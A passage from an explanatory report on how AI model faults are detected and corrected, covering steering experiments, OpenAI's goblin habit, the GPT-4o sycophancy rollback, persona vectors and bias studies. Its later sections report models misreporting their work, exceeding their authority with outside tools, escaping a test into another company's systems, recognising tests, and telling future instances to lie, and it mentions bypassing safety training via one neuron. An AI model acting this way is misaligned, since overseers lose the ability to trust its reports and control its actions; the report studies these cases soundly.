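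Galeone and colleagues regard 0.12 as a small but genuine alignment. Two random directions in this space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and three other models gave values between 0.13 and 0.20. But the alignment may come from the word lists. "I" counts in favour of both directions, "The" counts against both, and "It" counts in favour of detection and against refusal. The detecting direction averages five words on each side and the refusal direction four, so each shared word contributes 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20. If the words' lists of numbers were equally long and otherwise unrelated, the overlap alone would give a cosine of:

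(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

The 0.4 and 0.5 are the squared lengths of the two directions, with each word's list counted as length 1. The researchers used the same words for every model, which could explain why the values were so similar. This doesn't weaken their main point, since it suggests that the two directions are even less related than the cosine implies.

### What happened when the researchers pushed

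Adding the direction computed from the activations made Gemma refuse less and invent more, the opposite of the intended effect. A sparse-autoencoder feature that responded to 88% of the invented things and none of the real ones had no effect on refusals, even at 50 times its strength. Switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguished invented things from real ones also changed nothing.

Adding the detecting direction built from words reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%, a larger effect than the paper's title suggests, and the model still answered all 50 questions about real things. In a smaller test, Gemma refused 12 of 20 questions about invented things without steering. It refused 17 when steered along the detecting direction and 16 when steered along the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detecting direction. A difference of one question in 20 means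 little, but the test offers no evidence that the refusal direction controls the behaviour better.

The researchers then tilted the detecting direction 15 degrees towards refusal. At the strength they used, 15 units, the tilt increases movement along the refusal direction from 1.8 units to about 5.6. On new questions with obviously invented names, refusals rose from 40% to 73%. On more plausible questions, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora, they rose from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. An operator might find this useful, but the researchers did not try the untilted direction on the same questions, so it is unknown how much the tilt contributed.

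One likely reason for the weak control is that other parts of the activations influence the output much more. When Gemma was asked about Norlandia and was about to repeat the name, "Nor" had a probability of about 99% at the last layer examined. The part of the activations perpendicular to the detecting direction was about 12 times as large as the part along it, and removing the part along it barely changed the prediction. The same imbalance was present for real places, where the model answered correctly, so it can explain why the detecting direction has little influence but not why Gemma makes things up.

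### The angle does not predict what can be steered

An operator could compute such an angle from published weights without running the model. If small angles meant easy control, the operator would know in advance which tendencies an internal edit could correct. Galeone and colleagues considered using their measure this way but rejected the idea.

The code fences are the clearest counterexample. Their cosine was perfect only because the researchers used the same direction to detect the fences and to remove them. When they computed a detecting direction from the activations, as they had for invented facts, it was almost at right angles to the direction that removed the fences. If the cosine predicted how well steering works, the fences should have been as hard to remove as the invented facts, but steering removed them every time.

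The measure also relies on each behaviour having a single detecting direction. The two directions that separated invented things from real ones had a cosine of only 0.11, so the angle to the refusal direction depends on which one the researcher chooses.

Models with similar angles also behaved differently. Llama 3.2-1B refused every question about invented things, Qwen 2.5-1.5B refused about 40%, and the two Gemma models mostly made up answers. Gemma 2-9B had almost the same cosine as the smaller Gemma model but resisted the steering that had worked on the smaller one.

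The two behaviours did differ in how well the direction that controlled each one also worked as a detector. The direction that removed code fences separated the two formats with an AUC of about 1, while the refusal direction separated invented things from real ones with an AUC of only about 0.7. But an operator can run this check only after finding a direction that controls the behaviour, so it can't show in advance whether one exists. The evidence for the check also comes from only two behaviours. Galeone and colleagues point to another case in which the same part of a model allows both detection and control. In a 2026 study by Kazemi and colleagues, suppressing a single neuron in each of seven models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, bypassed their safety training, and the same neuron detected harmful requests well.

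### Four attempts to correct missed medical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model's errors in a task closer to real use. The model read a patient's message or a note about a patient and had to say whether it described a hazard that needed action. A doctor wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes. Three doctors agreed on the right answers, classing 144 cases as hazards and 256 as harmless.

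Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, although a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The other model, Steerling-8B, detected 51. It passes part of its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, and anyone who runs it can set the concepts' values directly.

Basu and colleagues then tried four methods of steering. For Steerling-8B, they changed the values of the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard. For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and fixed 20 hazard-related features at the levels typical of detected hazards. The other two methods are almost the same. Both compute the average difference between Qwen's activations for detected and missed hazards and add it at one layer. They call this activation patching when they do it at layer 22 and a truthfulness separator vector when they do it at layer 23.

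| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts set to zero (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85 fixed, 29 of 47 broken |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 fixed, 0 broken |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | None reported |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
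| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79 fixed, 7 of 65 broken |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Only at strength 5: 3 of 79 fixed, 9 of 65 broken |

The results for Steerling-8B cover only the cases written by a doctor. Changing its hazard concepts lost more correct detections than it gained, and changing random concepts did about as well. Despite their readable names, the chosen concepts had almost the same values in detected hazards as in missed ones, with an average difference of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers had very little basis for using them to correct the misses.

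The sparse autoencoder found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but adjusting the top 20 did not change any result. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. The autoencoder may also have been poor. They trained it on only 62,662 tokens, all from the same 400 cases. On average, 1,455 of its features were active for each token, though a sparse autoencoder is meant to use only a few.

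At strength 10, the separator vector fixed 15 more hazards than it broke. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, the separator vector fixed ten more than it broke, while a random direction broke six more than it fixed, so the improvement is probably due to the vector's particular direction. The separator vector still left 60 of the 79 errors uncorrected.

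### How much the medical result proves

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model represents internally and what it does, calculated by subtracting its 45% detection rate from the probe's 98% AUROC. These are different quantities, because AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases, while a detection rate depends on the threshold for reporting a hazard. A model could rank every hazard above every harmless case and still report only half the hazards because its threshold was too high.

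The probe may also have learned to detect something simpler than medical hazards, such as the source of a case. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A probe that detected only the source would correctly classify 92% of the hazards and 73% of the harmless cases, giving an AUROC of about 0.83. Probes at the model's first layer already scored 0.96, so much of the signal could come from wording. Testing the probe separately on the doctor-written cases and the real messages would give a better idea of what it had learned.

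Scoring by keywords exaggerated the number of errors. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and didn't recognise advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better version of the program raised Qwen's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%, so the model had flagged about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed, but in other words. Basu and colleagues reply, correctly, that the program treated steered and unsteered answers alike, but steering could still have "fixed" some of these cases merely by changing a phrase. The counts also cover only hazards, so they don't show whether the separator vector made the model raise false alarms about harmless messages.

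Both this study and the one on invented facts used small models, with at most nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the weights). Galeone and colleagues all work at one company, Alomana, and most of Basu's group work at another, Waymark. None of this discredits the results, but independent tests on larger models would make them more convincing. The medical study supports the modest conclusion that simple steering methods corrected a minority of the errors on a task where a probe separated the cases almost perfectly.

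### A direction that raises and lowers a judge's scores

Researchers have had more success with a task that resembles the company's. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and the grading model can react to details unrelated to quality. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models grade the same answers from 1 to 10 with and without such details. Llama-3.1-8B gave the original answers an average of 5.84. Adding a note that most earlier reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the average to 4.28. A note that most reviewers had liked it also lowered the average, to 5.38, while a claim that the answer had been carefully revised raised it to 6.61.

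To find a direction for each bias, the researchers kept only the pairs in which the added detail changed the grade by at least two points. They compared the activations with and without the detail, and used several methods to summarise the difference as a single direction. Adding the direction to the activations for an unaltered answer should lower its grade as if the detail were there, and subtracting it from the activations for an altered answer should restore the grade.

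| Added detail | Shift from adding the direction (points) | Shift from a random direction of equal size (points) | Share of the bias removed by subtracting the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note that reviewers disliked the answer | 3.43 | 0.31 | 61% |
| Marks questioning the answer's citations | 1.62 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Unfavourable remark about revision | 1.13 | 0.18 | 52% |

The shift is the average number of points the grades would have to move to turn one set into the other. The random figures are averages over five random directions, which the researchers added at the same layer and strength. Steering along the one direction moved the grades both ways, while steering along random ones barely moved them, which is good evidence that the direction affects grading. Xu and colleagues caution that the bias may not normally arise through this direction, and that they mean the steering as a test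 of cause and effect, not as a method for removing bias.

The researchers subtracted the direction only from answers they already knew had lost at least two points. In normal use, an operator would not know which answers those are, and steering every answer would also raise the grades of answers the detail had not affected. Even in the answers the researchers steered, between 38% and 48% of the bias remained.

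The direction also contains more than one bias. For the note about reviewers, when the researchers replaced it with directions for other biases at the same strength, grades moved by an average of 1.38 points, less than with the right direction but over four times as much as with a random one. Part of the direction may make the model grade more harshly in general, since the researchers had selected cases in which the grade fell. A company that subtracted such a direction to help southern applicants might raise everyone's scores.

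Some of these biases have an easier correction. The note about reviewers doesn't change the answer itself, so an operator who can recognise the note can delete it before the model sees it. Steering would be more useful when the detail is mixed in with relevant text, such as a southern college in a CV.

Xu and colleagues may have achieved better control because they built their directions from changes in behaviour. Galeone's detecting direction came closer to describing the question, since it distinguished invented things from real ones whether or not the model had made up an answer. The most successful method in the medical study also compared outcomes, in this case detected and missed hazards. No experiment has isolated this explanation, but a result from the grading study fits it. Classifiers trained on the model's activations recognised an unfavourable detail with an AUC of about 0.97,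 but when they predicted whether the detail would lower the grade, their AUC was 0.82 on kinds of questions not used in training.

### The same behaviour in different models

How well a direction that detects a tendency can steer it can also depend on the model. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) studied whether a model would abandon a task to help somebody in distress. In one scenario, the model was collecting coins when it saw someone being harassed. Cadile had other models write 50 pairs of texts, one empathic and one focused on the task, and used 35 pairs to find a direction in each of three small models. On the other 15 pairs, the direction from each model's best layer separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of at least 0.996.

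Steering gave very different results. Qwen2.5-7B changed in the intended direction in 65% of tests and Phi-3-mini in 62%, and both still wrote coherent text when Cadile steered them strongly towards or away from empathy. Dolphin, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to drop its safety guardrails, became more empathic in 94% of tests. But when he steered it away from empathy, it produced empty answers, fragments of code or the word "move" over and over. An operator who tested only steering towards empathy would think the method worked extremely well on Dolphin.

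Steering's success also varied by scenario. When the scenario involved a suicidal person, steering succeeded only half the time in Qwen and Phi-3, compared with 60% to 88% in the other scenarios. A single success rate for a model could therefore hide low success in the cases where an operator most needs to know what the model will do.

These figures are rough, because Cadile generated only five answers for each setting and did not compare steering with random directions. He did make that comparison for detection. The average AUROC of 100 random directions was 0.50, as expected, but because the test had only 30 texts, one in twenty scored about 0.86 or more by chance. The near-perfect scores are still clearly higher than that, but an AUROC of 0.85 on such a small test would be very weak evidence that a probe detects the tendency.

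The direction may also be mislabeled. On a separate set of 12 texts, Phi-3's activations lay on the non-empathic side even for empathic texts, though not as far. Cadile suggests that the direction may measure a lack of focus on the task more than empathy. If so, steering along it could make a model easier to distract without making it more empathic.

### Whether failed steering counts against understanding

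Orgad and colleagues were not writing about these particular studies, but their general argument offers a reply. They hold that an explanation of a behaviour is faithful only if intervening on the parts it identifies changes the behaviour as predicted and leaves unrelated behaviour alone. By this standard, a successful probe is not in itself an explanation. Galeone and colleagues had shown that Gemma represents the difference between real and invented places, but not what makes it invent an answer. Their failure to steer the model with the probe's information is therefore little evidence of what they could do if they understood the cause. With the code fences, they had found something that determined the behaviour, and they could control it completely.

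The methods in these studies were also crude. Most added a single direction at one or a few layers of a model with dozens. Orgad and colleagues argue that it is too early to write off the field, because the models it studies have existed in their present form for only about five years. They think the field has lacked clear standards of success more than it has lacked methods. Journals and conferences accept papers on new techniques without checking whether anyone can use them, and researchers tend to compare their techniques only with one another.

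They add that an insight into a model can be useful without any steering, for instance by showing which training examples cause a problem. They cite work in which robotics researchers traced the effect of individual demonstrations, removed the harmful ones, and got the best results to date with a third of the original data.

This is a good defence of the research, but it helps an operator less than it seems to. If only a successful intervention can show that researchers have found the cause, the operator can't be sure from an explanation alone that a correction will work. The operator would still have to apply the edit and repeat its tests.

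Orgad and colleagues accept a demanding version of that test. They want researchers to compare internal methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, and to show that the result holds on other models and leaves other abilities intact. They admit that many lines of research lack decisive evidence of an advantage. On AxBench, the benchmark mentioned earlier (Wu and colleagues, 2025), the ordinary alternatives often worked better. For the code fences, a plain instruction worked just as well as the edit. In hiring, however, affine concept editing closed gaps that four anti-bias instructions had left open.

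### Using the reading as an alarm

An operator who can detect an error but not correct it inside the model can still act on the warning. Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model unchanged and using a probe to flag cases for a person to review. Xu and colleagues tested a version of this idea on their graders. Their predictions of which answers would lose points were better than those of a language model that saw only the text (AUC 0.82 versus 0.63).

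Such an alarm has to work on the cases the operator will meet. The medical probe was trained on only 12 hazards in real patients' messages, so its overall score is weak evidence that it would catch another hazard in such a message.

The company can build a better alarm for name bias without a probe or access to activations. It can score every CV twice, once with a northern name and once with a southern one, and send the application to a recruiter whenever only one score reaches 70. This requires twice as much scoring, but it directly identifies the applicants whose result depends on the name. A probe would be more useful for biases that nobody can isolate by changing a few words.

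## Corrections that only the developer can make

The company that screens bookkeepers can rewrite its system prompt, delete names and score each CV twice. But if the four-point gap comes from the model's training, only someone who has the weights can remove it at its source. That is usually the developer, who can retrain the model, withdraw a version or decide not to release one. The company can report the gap and ask for a fix. Until then, it has to work around the gap or stop using the model, so it needs to know how long a fix is likely to take.

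### Why ChatGPT talked about goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such repair. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the models behind ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

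The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had launched by March 2026. A second analysis showed that the creatures clustered among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting whose system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the number of mentions per response was higher under Nerdy by a factor of:

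(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Usage records could show where the models mentioned goblins, but not the cause. The Nerdy prompt explained some of the playfulness, but goblin mentions had increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in its training was responsible.

The training was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out for giving higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

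OpenAI had applied that reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without the prompt. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, though from a much lower level without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

Reusing the model's own answers in training could then spread the habit further. Developers fine-tune models on examples of good answers, some of them written by earlier models. If a rewarded answer that mentioned a goblin became an example, the next round of training would teach the model to mention goblins too. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that seemed to be part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were justified.

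This explanation fits the evidence, but most of the evidence is correlational. Answers with goblins may also have contained more jokes, and the reward may have favoured the jokes. A firmer test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare how often each version mentions goblins. OpenAI does not report having done this.

### A repair that came too late for GPT-5.5

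OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. This step alone could not have ended them, because about 34% would have remained if former Nerdy users then saw them at the same rate as everyone else. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data.

Those last two changes could only help models OpenAI had not yet trained. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the model still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

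When employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins and other creatures during testing in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt as a stopgap. It began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and also forbade all other animals and creatures unless clearly relevant to the user's request, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The line appeared twice in the prompt, and the public learned of it when OpenAI posted the prompt on GitHub, as Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports.

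The instruction left the habit in the weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for anyone who wanted the creature references back. OpenAI gave no figures on how well the instruction worked. Instructions have often failed to remove hiring bias, but a forbidden word is easier to suppress because anyone can search the output for it. Since OpenAI added the instruction to Codex, an operator who built a different product on GPT-5.5 would presumably have had to write a similar one.

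It is unclear whether later models still have the habit, because OpenAI's account gives no figures for any model trained after the repair. Reports on the company's later models do not seem to mention goblins, but that is weak evidence that the habit has gone, because an instruction could be hiding it. Even if it has gone, its disappearance would not show which change was responsible, because OpenAI changed the reward and the training data together.

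The case offers some support for the view that understanding a tendency helps to correct it. Once OpenAI had found the specific cause, its engineers knew which reward to remove and which data to search. If they had only adjusted prompts until the goblins stopped, the reward would still have been there when they trained the next model. Sceptics can reply that OpenAI had measured the habit in November, yet GPT-5.5 still shipped with it the following spring, after OpenAI knew the cause. Part of the delay arose because OpenAI did not at first think the goblins were worth pursuing. The rest arose because finding a fault in the training does not fix a model that has already learned from it.

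### Withdrawing an update to GPT-4o

Developers can act much faster when they still have a version without the fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours, so the correction was complete about two days after the fault became clear.

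OpenAI could do this without knowing the cause, which it was still investigating after the rollback. Its early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward probably made the problem worse.

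Before the release, some expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although none explicitly called it sycophantic. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in its release process. The results of its existing tests were good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later called wrong. If the testers had named the problem more exactly, OpenAI could have built a test for it and weighed the result against the favourable ones, which might have changed the outcome.

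A rollback also has drawbacks. Users lost the update's candidate improvements to the model's memory and to how recent its information was. The older version also keeps whatever faults it had. OpenAI described its responses as "more balanced" than the update's, which does not mean they were free of flattery. A rollback is practical only when the fault is new. The goblins had become more common over several generations of models, so going back to a version without them would have meant giving up much of what the newer models could do.

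An operator who rents a model can sometimes do something similar by staying on an older version, but only while the developer offers it.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was an indirect measure or testers' impressions.

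### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI did not release

Seventeen months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI did block a launch, saying it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned for October. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and that it would push ahead with a task without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

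Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. This improvement and the overstepping may be connected, because a model that has learned to push through obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. Jain told the Journal that it is hard to keep a model within its limits while still letting it persist. If the two are connected, correcting either fault could bring back the other.

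GPT-6.1's predecessor had done very well on a test of this kind only weeks before. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authority. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1, partly because the model exceeded its authority. The reports do not give GPT-6.1's score on that test, so it may have failed the test or may have misbehaved only in other situations. Either way, an operator can't assume that a correction in one version will carry over to the next.

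Withholding a model protects every operator from its faults but does not correct them. OpenAI said it would look for the cause and keep working on the underlying model. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation.

The successor seems to have a milder form of one of the two faults. According to the summary in OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI compared the model with GPT-6, so the results don't show how much it improved on the cancelled version. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it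 was being tested, so its behaviour in ordinary use may be worse than the results suggest. In a later post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi complained that the model often does more than the user wanted, though this is one commentator's impression, not a measurement.

### Preventing a trait during training

In the cases so far, the developer acted after the model had acquired the fault. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed a method that developers can use during training. It relies on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as flattery.

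*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts with a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure uses this description to obtain two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without, and subtracts the average of the second group from that of the first.

The researchers compute a vector at different layers and keep the one that changes the model's behaviour most when added. Choosing the vector partly for its effect on behaviour gives some protection against picking a direction that can be used to detect a trait but not to control it.

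A developer can subtract the vector while the finished model runs, as in the steering experiments described earlier. To keep the model from learning a trait, the developer instead adds the vector during fine-tuning. Suppose a model's activations lie at 2 along the flattery direction, and the fine-tuning examples contain so much flattery that a model at 6 would fit them best. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until the activations reached 6. If the developer adds 4 to the activations throughout training, they are already at 6, so the examples no longer push the weights in that direction. When training ends, the developer stops adding 4, and the activations return to 2.

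In real training, some examples contain more flattery than others, and a change to the weights affects many directions at once. The model might also learn flattery in a way that does not involve this direction, in which case adding the vector would not prevent it. If the vector includes more than flattery, such as a generally friendly tone, adding it could stop the model from learning things the developer wants. To check for these problems, the developer would have to train a second model on the same examples without the vector, then compare the two for flattery and general ability. It would also be worth comparing the method with simply deleting the most flattering examples.

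The method also requires naming the trait before training starts. A developer who already worries about sycophancy can prepare a vector for it, but OpenAI was unlikely to prepare one for goblins before they first appeared. After counting the goblins in November 2025, OpenAI could in principle have tried the method on later models without knowing about the Nerdy reward, because the method needs only a description of the trait. An operator who fine-tunes a model with public weights can also use persona vectors.

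### Retraining an image model

In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) measured a bias in SteerViT before and after retraining. SteerViT takes a picture and a phrase such as "the red car" and marks the part the phrase describes. (The name refers to guiding the model with a phrase, not to adding a direction to its activations.) Its developers kept the weights of an existing image model unchanged and trained about 23 million extra parameters that let the phrase influence which part the model marks.

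The researchers gave SteerViT grids of four people who differed in race or gender, with each person appearing in every position. They used phrases, such as "the thief", that nothing in the picture linked to any one person. A model without bias would choose each of the four people equally often. SteerViT chose the Black person more often for crime words than for occupations. When all four people were women and the phrase was "the man", it chose the Black woman about three quarters of the time.

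The bias came from the extra parameters. When the researchers switched off the phrase's influence, the underlying image model favoured neither men nor the Black woman. The words "criminal" and "thief" did not appear in SteerViT's training captions, so filtering the captions for those words, as OpenAI filtered its data for creatures, would have removed nothing.

Knowing where the bias arose did not lead to a way of removing it without harming the model's accuracy. The bias entered mainly through the last two of the six layers that connect the phrase to the picture. Switching off the first of those two cut the model's bias toward choosing the Black person for crime words from 9.2 percentage points to 0.5, but its accuracy at pointing to what ordinary phrases describe fell from 82.6% to 66.4%. Weakening the phrase's influence at every layer did not remove the preference for men. Removing demographic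 directions from the encoding of the phrase made the model worse at finding what the phrase described.

Azizi and colleagues therefore retrained the extra parameters. In one version, they trained the model to spread its choice evenly over the four people whenever the phrase gave no visible reason to prefer anyone. In another, called SafeSteer, they also trained it to decline when a phrase named something absent or invisible, such as a person's religion. To preserve SafeSteer's accuracy, they trained it to imitate the original model's answers to ordinary phrases.

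| Test | Without bias | Original model | Trained for evenness only | SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra choices of the Black person for crime words over occupations, synthetic pictures | 0 points | 9.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| The same, photographs of real faces | 0 points | 4.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Extra choices of the Black person for "the monkey" over "the dog" | 0 points | 12.8 | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| Black woman chosen as "the man" among four women | 25% | 75.6% | 30.2% | 29.4% |
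| A woman chosen as "the person" among two women and two men | 50% | 15.4% | 51.1% | 39.7% |

The figures for the retrained models are averages over three training runs, and the test pictures were not used for training. SafeSteer's accuracy on ordinary phrases fell by less than one point, to 81.9%. The version trained only for evenness did better on crime words but overcorrected on "the monkey", and it got worse at following phrases that named a visible race, such as "the Black person".

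Teaching the model to decline did not remove the bias. The researchers trained another version only to decline, which it did reliably, but it still chose the Black woman as "the man" 69.9% of the time, and its bias on crime words was 10.1 points, about the same as before. A developer who checked only whether the model refused to point at "the criminal" would have thought the problem was solved.

SafeSteer worked less well on ordinary photographs. The original bias on crime words was smaller there, at 2.6 points, and SafeSteer reduced it only to 1.8. This was a reduction of about 30%, compared with about 85% on the synthetic grids, so an operator who had seen only the grid results would have expected far more from the correction. The preference for men improved more. In photographs with both men and women, the original model chose a woman as "the person" 24.5% of the time and SafeSteer 37.6%,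 while women made up 48.8% of the people shown. Azizi and colleagues suggest that closing the remaining gap on crime words would probably require training on natural photographs.

Azizi and colleagues did not develop SteerViT, but they could retrain it because its weights were public. This let them identify the bias and offer a correction in the same paper. Anyone already using the original model will still be affected by the bias until they replace the model.

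### What determines the delay

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within about two days, but took its first step against the goblins only after about four months. By then it understood the goblins much better than it had understood the sycophancy when it withdrew the update. The sycophancy was more urgent because it could harm people, and OpenAI had an earlier version ready to restore. To remove the goblins from the weights, it had to find the cause and then train another model.

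Operators may now learn about more faults before anyone can correct them. According to Pearl (2026), in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would publish reports of misbehaviour sooner, even if it had not "fully explained or mitigated" the behaviour. The first six reports described models that had, among other things, told future instances of themselves to lie, invented a citation and tried to use an access key left exposed.

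Early reports help operators who can act on them. If the developer of the company's screening model announced that it sometimes invented qualifications, the company could check every claimed certificate against the CV the same day. If the developer instead announced a bias between regions, the company could only use the workarounds it already has. The company would not learn from either announcement when to expect a corrected model.

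## What people do when told that a model is biased

While it waits for a corrected model, the company that screens bookkeepers can tell its recruiters about the four-point gap and ask them to allow for it. The recruiters can overrule a score, which meets one of the conditions for effective oversight. European law relies on people in their position to supervise hiring tools. But the warning will narrow the gap only if it leads them to overrule the right scores. Researchers have tested whether people resist a model's bias when they notice it, when someone warns them, and when they can see how the model works.

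### Noticing a political bias

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans (150 Republicans and 149 Democrats) discuss politics with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and hidden instructions made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Nobody told the participants that it might be biased. In one task, they gave their opinions on little-known subjects before and after asking the chatbot about them. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans, and could change their division after discussing it with the chatbot.

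The biased chatbots changed people's minds, even when the bias ran against their own party. On subjects that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved further towards the conservative position than Democrats who used the neutral one. Their odds of moving at least a given distance in that direction were about 2.7 times as high (a log odds ratio of 0.98). Among Republicans, the liberal chatbot cut the same odds by slightly more than half (a log odds ratio of −0.79).

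In the budget task, Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

At the end, the researchers asked participants whether the chatbot had been biased. Of those who had used a biased chatbot, 54% said it probably or definitely was. Recognising the bias made no significant difference to how far their opinions or budgets had moved.

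This is weaker evidence than an experiment on warnings would give. People who noticed the bias may have differed from the rest in other ways, and some may have noticed it only when asked, after they had made their choices. Only 101 people recognised it, spread over two parties and two kinds of bias, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge.

People who said they knew more about AI than most seemed slightly less susceptible to the model's bias. The difference was clearest among Democrats discussing conservative subjects. In the budget task, knowledge seemed to matter only for Democrats' spending on veterans and Republicans' spending on public safety, and neither result reached the usual 5% significance level. If the researchers tested all 12 combinations of party with subject or budget item, chance alone would produce about one result as strong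 as the weakest of these three. People who know a lot about AI may also be more sceptical in general, so these results don't show that teaching people about AI would protect them.

### Explicit warnings

A group at Cornell University that includes Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman has tested warnings about bias in a writing assistant that completes people's sentences. In the group's earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), the assistant's suggestions favored one side of a debate about social media. Most participants did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). The article quotes Naaman, who said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

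In the newer experiments, published in March 2026, more than 2,500 participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who received biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who did not. This was true even of those who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of the people the AI helped called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

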